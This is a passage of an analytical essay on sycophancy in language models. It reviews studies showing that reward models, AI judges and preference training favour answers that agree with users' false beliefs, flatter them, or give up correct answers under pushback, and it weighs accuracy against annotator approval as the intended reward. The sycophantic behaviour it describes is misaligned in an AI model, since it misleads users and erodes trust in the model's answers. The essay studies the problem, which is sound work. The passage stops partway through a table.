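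Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to remove such differences in polish. They generated 100 questions that reveal an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had GPT-4o answer them. A language model rewrote each answer to agree with the user more, then rewrote that version to remove the agreement. Because both rewrites went through the same kind of processing, they should differ mainly in sycophancy, unlike a rewrite and its original. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided.

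People chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time. Four open reward models, all trained on the same public set of comparisons, chose it at a similar rate. Three commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. If developers replace some human comparisons with AI ones, the AI comparisons may favor sycophantic answers more than the human ones did, though newer judges may do better.

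Reward models and people favored flattery at similar rates, but they often disagreed on individual pairs. The reward models favored a different version from the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen by coin flip. Their scores were therefore a poor guide to when people would prefer flattery. An assistant trained on those scores could flatter where people don't like it, and an audit that compared only the average rates would miss this.

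Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models to penalize sycophancy. They took pairs of answers in which neither was sycophantic, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it sycophantic, and trained the models to prefer the other answer. The same method reduced the models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but for sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already been choosing sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the retraining made them choose such answers even less often.

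Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, which is accurate if human votes are the standard. A developer who wanted accuracy might be glad of a reward model that favors flattery less than the public does. The answer also depends on the kind of flattery in the pairs. In the paper's sample rewrite, a plain answer on the benefits of exercise becomes "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", followed by praise for the insightful question. Giving such praise a low score is different from favoring answers that contradict the user. The pairs also used only single questions in English, so they don't show how a reward model would score an assistant that gives in during an argument.

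Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with factual errors. They took questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar sets, and either added a user's wrong guess or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one, and was similar across question sets and reward models.

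These reward models favored the truthful answer on most prompts, which fits the preference model for Claude 2, which usually favored an explained correction. But they favored the sycophantic answer on 30% to 40% of prompts. That is a large minority for questions with known answers, where a reward that tracked accuracy would always favor the truthful one. The answers were also written for the test. An assistant's own answers might agree less convincingly or correct the user more gracefully, and either would change the gap between the scores.

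### What optimization then produces

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gap predicts behavior. They divided the prompts into those where the reward favored agreement and those where it favored correction, then applied best-of-N sampling to answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's error more often in the first group and less often in the second. They had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so the way they grouped the prompts didn't guarantee this result. The finding suggests that a developer could score a few dozen sample answers to predict which prompts will produce more flattery.

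The sign of the gap does not determine the average effect across prompts. If 35% of prompts push toward agreement and 65% push away from it, average agreement can rise or fall, depending on the size of the gaps and how often the model agreed at the start. Shapira and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and found the reinforcement-learned version more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is consistent with amplification, but it is a comparison of two finished models, and the reinforcement learning may have changed other things that affect agreement.

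Results from Anthropic's own training were mixed. Sharma and colleagues first tried best-of-N sampling, using the Claude 2 preference model to pick from up to 32 answers by a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. This made Claude 1.3 less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. It also reduced mimicry, in which an assistant repeats a user's mistake, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a Sylvia Plath poem because the user attributed it to her. A version of the preference model prompted to favor truthful answers did better still.

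During the actual reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, mimicry increased, even though the same preference model had reduced it in the other setting. Claude 2 also tailored its feedback more to the user's opinion. The two settings differed in starting model, prompts and optimization method, and Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction to future work. They conclude only that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that training did not remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the preference model strongly penalized it.

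*Don't Blame The Preferences* follows up the point about the starting model with three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The table gives their sycophancy rates on three tests, just before and just after the preference stage. In the first test, users object to correct answers on math and medical questions. In the second, a user describes their background and views, then asks the model to take a side. The third uses the advice questions from *ELEPHANT*.

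| What the model does | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Over all nine, the average change is an increase of about 0.3 points. In every case the model had at least 92% of its later sycophancy score before it saw a single comparison.

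These numbers are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that annotators like agreement and training amplifies it several times over. This may be partly because a model that already sides with the user 92% of the time can't become much more agreeable, and the factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula from Shapira and colleagues is small at that rate. But that can't be the whole explanation, since several rates near 50% went down.

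The measured effect also depends heavily on the test. In the test by Blank and colleagues, OLMo 3's rate of switching to a wrong answer rose by 20 percentage points at the preference stage, but the comparable rise in the table is 3.3 points. In the table's test, the user's objections escalate in four steps, ending with a citation, and OLMo 3 gave in 60.5% of the time even before preference training. A gentler challenge leaves more room for that rate to rise. Claims that preference training does or does not cause sycophancy in OLMo 3 should therefore specify the kind of pressure.

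After the preference stage, OLMo 3's developers used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This raised the rate of siding with the user's opinion from 81.8% to 93.5%, a much larger increase than in the preference stage. Such a program doesn't reward agreement with the user, so annotators' preferences can't directly explain the rise. It may be a side effect of training on unrelated tasks, which would make a wrongly learned goal a better explanation than a misspecified reward, but the study did not test this.

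The earlier stages look like the main source of sycophancy in these three models. To find out what in the data might be responsible, *Don't Blame The Preferences* compares each model's internal activations when it gives the answer that agrees with the user and when it gives the other answer. The average difference is a direction in those activations. Pushing the model along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but had almost no effect on OLMo 3. Every training text can then be scored by how far it points in that direction.

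In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so by this measure the comparisons favored sycophancy, consistent with the studies of people's choices. But the example answers from the previous stage, supervised fine-tuning, scored about as high on average as the preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from supervised fine-tuning.

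That evidence is suggestive but weaker than the before-and-after rates. Counting examples reveals little about how much each one changes the model, and the paper acknowledges that its scores do not establish causes. High-scoring texts also tended to contain words such as "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring ones were drier, so the direction may partly reflect cheerfulness.

It is less clear how early in training sycophancy appears. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early study found it in models that had only learned to continue text, but that a later attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's models failed. The three open models do show sycophancy at that stage, abandoning correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. However, such models often produce malformed replies, which makes them hard to grade.

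Even if supervised fine-tuning is the main source of sycophancy, human preferences may have contributed indirectly. Larger commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the example data for these three models. A small model trained on their answers could pick up a tendency to agree that came from the larger models' annotators. As a first check, *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured a separate dataset of human preferences along the sycophancy direction and found that it scored lower than either the example answers or the comparisons. Ruling out this indirect influence would require the larger models' training records, which their developers have not published.

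## Accuracy as the reference reward

Accuracy is the most obvious candidate for the intended reward. On this proposal, training should have favored the true answer, or the best-supported one when the truth is uncertain, whatever the user believes. The user's opinion could count as evidence, but training would not reward pleasing the user.

The proposal has several advantages. Many questions have an answer key, so a developer can check the reward for mistakes. The key is also the same for everyone (18 − 12 is 6 for the annotator, the user and the developer), so for such questions it doesn't matter whose wishes count. And accuracy is probably close to what most people would say they want. *Don't Blame The Preferences* cites earlier research in which truthfulness was what people most often demanded of AI.

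### Swapping the preference model

Nobody seems to have retrained a commercial assistant from the same start with accuracy as its only reward. Sharma and colleagues came closest, by swapping the preference model in best-of-N sampling. They took the version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness and prompted it to argue deceptively for each of their 266 misconceptions. For each one they drew 4,096 answers, some of which refuted the misconception despite the prompt. Then they compared three ways of choosing the best answer:

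- the preference model behind Claude 2,
- the same preference model, after an added exchange in which the user asks for a purely factual assessment and the assistant agrees to give one, and
- an "oracle" that picks a truthful answer whenever the sample contains one.

On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model still selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the oracle. Across all misconceptions, the preference model with the added request did better than the ordinary one but worse than the oracle.

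If accuracy is the reference reward, the 50-point drop counts against the preference model. A truthful answer was available for about three-quarters of the hardest misconceptions, and the preference model did not select it in about two-thirds of those cases. The same model wrote the answers throughout, so only the choice of reward can explain the difference. The groups are small, though. If all eight difficulty levels were about the same size, the hardest had about 33 misconceptions, and the number of sycophantic answers fell from roughly 25 to 8.

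The oracle is also a very demanding comparison. It succeeds if just one of the 4,096 answers is a refutation, however clumsy, while the preference model has to score that refutation above the most persuasive of several thousand falsehoods. A preference model could fail this test even if it scored true answers higher in most ordinary comparisons. Sharma and colleagues did find that choosing with the Claude 2 preference model made the answers less sycophantic than they were initially. So the reward reduced sycophancy on the whole, but not nearly enough for someone who wants accuracy.

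The oracle fails only when none of the 4,096 answers counts as truthful. The model had been told to deceive, and that prompt may be enough to explain the 25% that even the oracle could not remove. The model may also have been unable to refute some of the claims. The 25% should therefore not be attributed to a wrongly learned goal.

Some of the residue could come from the grading. Claude 2 decided which answers were truthful, but it was told to ignore whether the claim was true and check only whether the answer clearly refuted it. A careful answer that left some room for doubt could therefore fail. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they used may be true. The hardest group includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, which are at least arguable. If a claim is true, this oracle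 would reward an answer that wrongly contradicts the user.

Selection also differs from retraining in that it can only choose among answers the model already gives, whereas training can make a rare answer common. Selection leaves the model unchanged, so it can't show what the model would have learned from the better reward or how it would then behave on new prompts. Since every prompt in this experiment contained a supposed misconception, a reward for contradicting the user would have done as well as a reward for truth. A model trained to contradict users might do so even when they are right.

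Anyone who actually retrained the model would also have to decide which stage of training to start from. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Repeating only that stage with an accurate reward would test the reward used there, but not the effects of earlier training.

Some models have been trained with rewards for correct answers, and this did not make them less sycophantic. OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions much more often after its last training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Tülu 3 went through a similar stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports six sycophancy rates across the two models, and five of them rose, though most of the increases were under two points. The stage added new tasks instead of changing the reward on the old ones, so this was not a run of the retraining test. But the results suggest that rewarding correct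 solutions to exercises won't by itself teach a model to disagree with users. The training prompts probably need to include users who are wrong.

### A penalty on agreement with false beliefs

Instead of replacing the annotators' reward with accuracy, a developer could keep it and correct only its bias toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It lowers the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief and leaves all other rewards alone. For a given prompt, the penalty is

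$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\ln m_1-\ln m_0}{\beta}\right\}$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average exponential weights of agreeing answers and of all other answers, so there is no penalty when training would reduce agreement anyway.

Suppose the user's claim is false and the numbers match the poem example, where a reward gap of 0.20 raised agreement from 30% to 54%. The penalty is then also 0.20, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so the reward still favors clear answers over muddled ones, both among agreeing answers and among corrections. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced.

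This is a more modest aim than accuracy. If the starting model endorsed the claim 90% of the time, the penalty would leave it at 90%, whereas a strong reward for accuracy would push it toward zero. The penalty removes the sycophancy that one stage of training added, but not the sycophancy that was already there.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, and they point out practical difficulties. A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty for all false beliefs. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a user only implies a view or an answer endorses it by omission. A model trained against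 a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

The more basic difficulty is that someone must decide which user beliefs are false before applying the penalty, and the formula doesn't specify how. Suppose a user's belief is true, annotators prefer agreement by 3 to 1, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, ordinary training would raise agreement to 56%. If someone has wrongly listed the belief as false, the penalty keeps agreement at 30%, and the model learns nothing from the annotators' correct preference. Such mistakes should be rare for arithmetic and geography, but for much of what people tell an assistant, it isn't clear that the belief can be classified as true or false.

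### Claims without an answer key

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort users' claims under seven labels, because two were not enough to tell appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. The examples in the table are theirs, except the one for the value-based claim, and the last column applies the accuracy proposal to each label.

| Label | Example | What a reward for accuracy would favor |
|---|---|---|
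| Valid | The Earth orbits the Sun | Agreement |
| Partially valid | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet | Agreement with the part that holds up, plus the missing qualification |
| Invalid | The Great Wall of China is visible from space | Correction |
| Unsupported | Turmeric cures arthritis | Pointing out that good evidence is lacking |
| Contested | Remote work is more productive | A fair account of the evidence on both sides |
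| Religious or value-based | Breaking a promise is always wrong | Getting any factual parts right, and nothing further |
| Unverifiable | My boss yelled at me today | Very little, since the model can't check |

A reward for the best-supported answer can still guide responses about turmeric and remote work, because an answer can be accurate about uncertainty. It no longer gives guidance when the subject is values or personal experience. For value-based claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the model to engage respectfully without validating or challenging them. That may be a sensible rule, but it concerns how to treat people, and no fact about the world makes it correct.

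Even where the facts are fairly clear, accuracy doesn't determine how much a model should object. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label the harm of wrongly agreeing and the harm of wrongly pushing back separately. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being wrong. If both mistakes are equally harmful, endorsing the claim is better. If wrongly endorsing it would do five times as much harm as wrongly challenging it, challenging it is better, because 0.3 × 5 is more than 0.7 × 1. Two developers who agree on the 30% could still want different answers from the model because they weigh the harms differently.

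In one worked case, five doctors have called a user healthy, and the user concludes that the doctors are incompetent or hiding something. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider two replies acceptable. One tells the user "You're an expert on your own body" and recommends finding a doctor who listens. The other notes that five doctors is a lot of independent agreement and that stress can cause real symptoms. A reward for accuracy would presumably favor the second reply, because it weighs the evidence.

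People also differ over whether agreement is inappropriate. The three researchers whose labels were used to check the AI grader were still split two to one on 28 of 297 exchanges after discussing their disagreements. Whenever the grader differed from their majority, it marked agreement as inappropriate where the majority had not. This bias is tolerable in measurement, but using the grader's scores as a reward could train a model to challenge people more than the researchers would want. The researchers also state that their scoring doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer.

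Praise for a first poem is a question of taste. The feedback test that Sharma and colleagues used catches an assistant whose praise depends on the user's opinion of the poem, but one that gushes over every poem equally would pass. Accuracy can rule out telling the beginner that a good magazine would take the poem if it wouldn't, and it covers whether the meter breaks in the third line. It can't determine whether to mention the meter to someone who has just written their first poem, or how warmly to speak about the one good image. A writing teacher would probably answer a beginner and a professional differently without lying to either.

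Grief is an even harder case. Suppose a user's father has died and the user writes, "I should have made him see a doctor sooner." If an earlier visit would have helped, "There was nothing you could have done" might be false, and a reward for accuracy would penalize it. But offering condolences and explaining how often earlier treatment succeeds might both be accurate, and most people would find the explanation cruel unless the user had asked for it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* does not count appropriate empathy as sycophancy. That seems right, but somebody has to decide what is appropriate, and they wouldn't use accuracy as the standard.

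### Rational updating as a substitute

A user's objection to an answer raises a different problem, because there is a correct answer and the model may not know it. Probability theory can help determine how far the model should defer. Suppose users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the model was 90% sure of its answer, an objection should lower its confidence to 75%, and it should keep the answer. If it was only 60% sure, its confidence should fall to 33%, and it should reconsider. On this view, deference is sycophantic only when it goes further than the objection justifies as evidence.

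Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, built a measure of sycophancy on this idea that needs no answer key. They ask a model how likely a claim $X$ is, and how likely some piece of evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to $X$ once it has the evidence:

$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{\hat P(E\mid X)\,\hat P(X)}{\hat P(E\mid X)\,\hat P(X)+\hat P(E\mid \neg X)\,\big(1-\hat P(X)\big)}$$

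The hats mark the model's own estimates. If it gives an action a 40% chance of being moral, and estimates that the evidence is twice as likely if the action is moral as if it isn't, its updated estimate should be 57%. Atwell and colleagues compare this figure with what the model reports in three situations: with the evidence alone, when a named third person believes the claim, and when the user does. They measure sycophancy by how much the reported figure shifts from the third person to the user, since only the source of the opinion has changed. They tested forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgements, and judgements of what is acceptable in different cultures.

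All six models shifted more in response to the user's opinion than to the third person's, but the size of the difference varied widely. For GPT-4o mini, the extra shift would raise a probability of 50% to about 52%. Most of its total shift came from hearing an opinion at all, regardless of whose it was, and a simple before-and-after test would have counted that as sycophancy. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, the extra shift would raise 50% to 76%, and the third person's opinion had almost no effect.

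Deference sometimes made the models more rational by this standard. The user's opinion usually added to the error when a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, but when it had reacted too little, agreeing with the user tended to bring it closer to the figure from Bayes' rule. Atwell and colleagues describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason. This is also a concern for the retraining test, because a model could score well on the reference while still deferring to users for no good reason.

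They then used this standard to train the smallest Llama. They picked the 600 of its own answers that best followed Bayes' rule and trained it to give those probabilities whether or not somebody had expressed an opinion. The extra shift for the user fell by about 90%, but the shift for a third person's opinion, close to zero before, became large, so the total movement fell by only a third. When they averaged five answers to each question instead of taking one, the total rose. The model had partly learned to treat everyone's opinion the way it used to treat the user's. A variant trained on pairs of answers, with the more rational one preferred, reduced the total whether they took one answer or averaged five. Both versions add training to a finished model rather than retraining it from the start, but they show that a developer can train on this standard without asking anyone which answer they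 like.

Where accuracy can't serve as the reference reward, this measure of rationality comes close to doing so for the user who objects, with two reservations. Its target $P^*(X\mid E)$ leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that rationally gave that opinion some weight would count as less rational. Comparing the user with a named stranger also assumes that both are equally likely to know the answer. Users know more than a stranger about their own workplace, though perhaps not about a medical diagnosis they are guessing at.

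The standard offers less guidance on moral claims. A model with appalling moral views could follow Bayes' rule perfectly, and Atwell and colleagues say they are testing whether a model's judgements are consistent with one another, not whether they are morally correct. Still, if a model's view of right and wrong depends on who is asking, we can detect that fault without knowing the right answer. For the poem and the bereaved user, the standard can keep the model's private estimate steady, but it doesn't determine how much of that estimate the model should share.

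*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) also starts from the model's own beliefs. It treats the belief the model acquired in training as the truthful one, and sycophancy as the rate at which the model reports the user's view instead. This fits cases where a model reasons to one answer and then gives the opposite one. But if the model's belief is wrong and the user's is right, reporting its own belief is honest but inaccurate, so a developer who wants accuracy would need some other check.

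### Equally accurate answers

Two equally accurate answers can differ greatly in how much they flatter the user. Most obviously, one can compliment the user on a thoughtful question before giving the same facts as the other. An answer can also flatter more subtly through which true things it mentions.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested the subtler kind on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them over three rounds, with a chatbot supplying a new example after each guess. The rule was that all three numbers are even. One chatbot was instructed to confirm guesses, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8, 10, 12. Another gave even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess. Both were supposed to give only examples that fit the rule, yet 8.4% of participants found the rule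 with the confirming chatbot and 29.5% with the fixed list. Participants who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, with no instructions about which examples to choose, did no better than those with the confirming one. Only 5.9% of them found the rule, and the group's confidence rose by a similar amount.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show by simulation how this can go badly wrong over a long conversation. In each round their chatbot has two facts to choose from, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, so it reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. A chatbot that never lies but picks a fact supporting the user's current opinion whenever it can will report a misleading fact 64% of the time if the user is leaning the wrong way. Some simulated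 users became almost certain of a falsehood, although they reasoned perfectly from what they heard and heard nothing untrue. This happened less often than with a chatbot that could also make things up. The model is simple, and its users at first did not know that the facts were selected, but warning them reduced the problem without removing it.

A defender of accuracy could reply that the reward should cover what the user ends up believing, not just each sentence of the answer. That would penalize both kinds of selective truth. But it would also give up much of what made accuracy attractive, since the right answer would depend on the user and no answer key could supply it. It might even reward exaggerating the evidence to a stubborn user, if that brought them closer to the truth.

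Rewarding accuracy would still not reduce compliments that mislead nobody. If a flattering answer and a plain one leave the user equally well informed, they get the same score, so ideal training doesn't change how often the model gives each. A model that opened 80% of its answers with praise before retraining would still do so 80% of the time afterward. Under the retraining test, this praise wouldn't count as a fault in the learned goal, because it isn't a failure when judged by accuracy.

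## Annotators' approval as the reference reward

Accuracy can't determine how warmly an assistant should speak about someone's first poem, but people who compare answers make that judgement all the time. The next candidate for the intended reward is therefore annotators' preference. By this standard, if most annotators choose the enthusiastic answer about peeling oranges, the assistant should have learned to be enthusiastic.

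Using annotators' approval as the reference reward has practical advantages. It works for condolences and poems as well as arithmetic, because an annotator can always pick one of two answers. Nobody has to write down in advance what makes advice good. The developer also already has the data, because preference training uses the same comparisons.

If annotators' approval is the reference, the reward can still be at fault when the preference model misrepresents the annotators' choices, as with the earlier model that could detect agreement but not validity. But an assistant ideally trained on an accurate preference model passes the retraining test however much it flatters, so the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the annotators' choices should be the reference.

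### What annotators are asked, and who they are

Anthropic came close to adopting the proposal when it collected HH-RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they did not aim to define "helpful" and mostly let the crowdworkers interpret it as they saw fit. Crowdworkers held their own conversations with a model, asking for help with any task that involved only text. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. (In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer.)

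Since Anthropic let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, it seems fair to treat their choices as the intended reward for helpfulness. This reasoning doesn't extend to honesty, because a crowdworker who prefers an answer endorsing a falsehood has arguably misapplied the instruction, even if sincerely. Bai and colleagues also say they did not focus on honesty because they expected techniques other than pure human feedback to work better for it.

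Annotators were asked for different judgements in the other two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters in Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they personally like. Community Alignment was designed to study how values differ, so its annotators may judge answers with values more in mind. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers play the part of a user. These differences in role might help explain why the preference for agreement was clear in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena but almost absent in Community Alignment. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and annotators, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

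*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first only in the training comparisons, and this was the instruction that made the shoplifting tips so hard to classify. For the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

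That remark counts against taking the training comparisons as the intended reward. According to OpenAI, the comparisons reflected a priority that the company did not hold. They did so because deciding when a model should refuse a user would have required difficult design choices, which Ouyang and colleagues left to future work. Where the two priorities conflict, the same contractor could approve an answer on one day and reject it on another without changing their mind. "Annotators' approval" is therefore incomplete as a reference reward unless it specifies the question the annotators were answering.

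Some experimental evidence shows that instructions affect sycophancy, though it comes from AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they wrote grading criteria that emphasized it and criteria that suppressed it, then trained a small Llama model on the judge's grades. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the criteria emphasized the values than when they suppressed them. This effect is modest, given that the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, only the grading criteria differed within each pair, so a developer can change how sycophantic an assistant becomes without changing the judge.

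The choice of annotators matters too. OpenAI hired its contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful answers. Ouyang and colleagues state that the resulting model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

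The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is meant to draw on a wider population. The paper reports results for all annotators and for a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. In India, men made up 69% of all annotators and 54% of the balanced subset. If Indian men and women preferred different answers, the two samples would yield different rewards, and the developer would have to choose between them. Even a sample that matches a country's population may not match the people who use the assistant there.

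Annotators within one group agree fairly often, but far from always. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high, since researchers on an earlier summarization project had agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

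An agreement rate of 73% could arise in very different ways. Every comparison might split the annotators about 84 to 16, with a clear majority each time. Or the annotators might all agree on 45% of the comparisons and divide evenly on the other 55%. In the second case, they have no preference as a group on more than half of the comparisons, and whatever the preference model learns about those comes from chance or from other prompts. Comparisons that involve flattery of a weak poem could easily be among them.

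Another result suggests that the contractors' preferences overlapped more than chance would explain. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained preference models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other contractors too, though it may apply less well to people OpenAI wouldn't have hired.

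### People who rate answers to their own prompts

It may also matter whether annotators wrote the prompt. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' requests and had to infer what the customer wanted. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF and the voters in Chatbot Arena judged answers in their own conversations.

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why any annotator might prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim. The answer may feel kinder or save the user's face, which could appeal even to an annotator who knows the claim is false. Or the annotator may believe the claim and think the answer is correct. The second reason underlies their conjecture that people reward agreement more when rating answers to their own prompts, since a stranger is less likely to share the misconception.

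An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose one person in five holds a certain misconception. People who hold it choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. A random panel chooses agreement in 40% of comparisons, but people who write the misconception into their prompts choose it in 80%. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, ideal training with $\beta = 5$ lowers agreement to 5% when the panel judges and raises it to almost 100% when the people who wrote the prompts judge.

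Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture. A good test would have each person rate answers to their own prompts and to a stranger's, under the same instructions. HH-RLHF is a doubtful test case even though its crowdworkers wrote the prompts, because someone paid to play a user may type a claim without believing it.

If the conjecture is right, independent annotation should reduce agreement with factual errors, but it isn't obviously the better reference reward for everything else. An independent annotator has to guess the purpose of a request, which the person who wrote it knows. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a user intended may differ from what a contractor reading the prompt thought was intended.

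### Is there a stable preference to recover?

An annotator's choice reveals a preference only if the annotator has one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold such preferences by secretly swapping their choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, they saw their chosen answer on a new page and were asked to justify it. On four of each person's ten pages, the rejected answer appeared instead, under a heading that presented it as their choice.

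Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. In one comparison about why Lucifer is called the morning star, a participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice *choice blindness*, and earlier experiments had found it in choices between faces and in moral opinions.

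The experiment swapped the answers after people had chosen, so it tested whether they notice a substitution, not whether they would choose the same answer again. It therefore does not show that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the justification fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that people remembered some of their reasons. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either one. Some participants may also have noticed and kept quiet, since nine who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The page displayed only one answer, which made the swap harder to spot than if both had stayed in view. Wu leaves the more direct test, repeating the same comparisons later, to future work.

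In the same study, Wu's participants chose the same answer as the original HH-RLHF crowdworker only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single label from this training dataset is therefore a poor guide to what the next person will choose. But random variation between people doesn't rule out the proposal, because it averages out over many labels. If annotators lean 55 to 45 toward agreement, 10,000 independent comparisons are enough to estimate that lean to within about one percentage point.

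Averaging works less well if the errors fall mostly on close comparisons. Wu trained preference models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing the 30% of labels where the preferred answer had the smallest lead nearly eliminated the gap in scores between preferred and rejected answers, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest lead left most of the gap intact. When Wu reversed half of all labels at random, which removes any real preference, the smaller model tended to score longer answers higher, so an assistant trained on its scores would pursue a preference that no annotator had expressed.

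AI judges would not necessarily be steadier. Wu also calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, which was easy because their earlier reply was still in view. When the experimenter instead said that the other answer was much better, the median model switched to it 91.4% of the time. An AI judge may therefore change its preference when given a hint about what the developer wants to hear. The result doesn't measure the error rate of AI-generated labels, because nobody argues with the judge in ordinary annotation.

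### Pooling annotators who use different criteria

Even if every annotator is perfectly consistent, the reward learned from their choices may match none of their preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of *hidden context*, their term for information that affects annotators' choices but is unavailable to the preference model. It could be the annotator's income, the day of the week, or whether the annotator cares more about accuracy or kindness.

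They prove that preference training then ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared. Because Borda count averages over all opponents, it can rank one answer above another that most annotators prefer.

Suppose a beginner's weak poem gets three answers. One is frank, one is kind but overpraises the poem, and one is gushing and calls it a masterpiece. Sixty percent of annotators judge by accuracy and rank the answers, from best to worst, as frank, kind, gushing. The other 40% judge by how supportive the answers are and rank them kind, gushing, frank. Each annotator always picks the answer they rank higher. The table shows how often the answer in each row wins.

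| Answer | Against frank | Against kind | Against gushing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Kind | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
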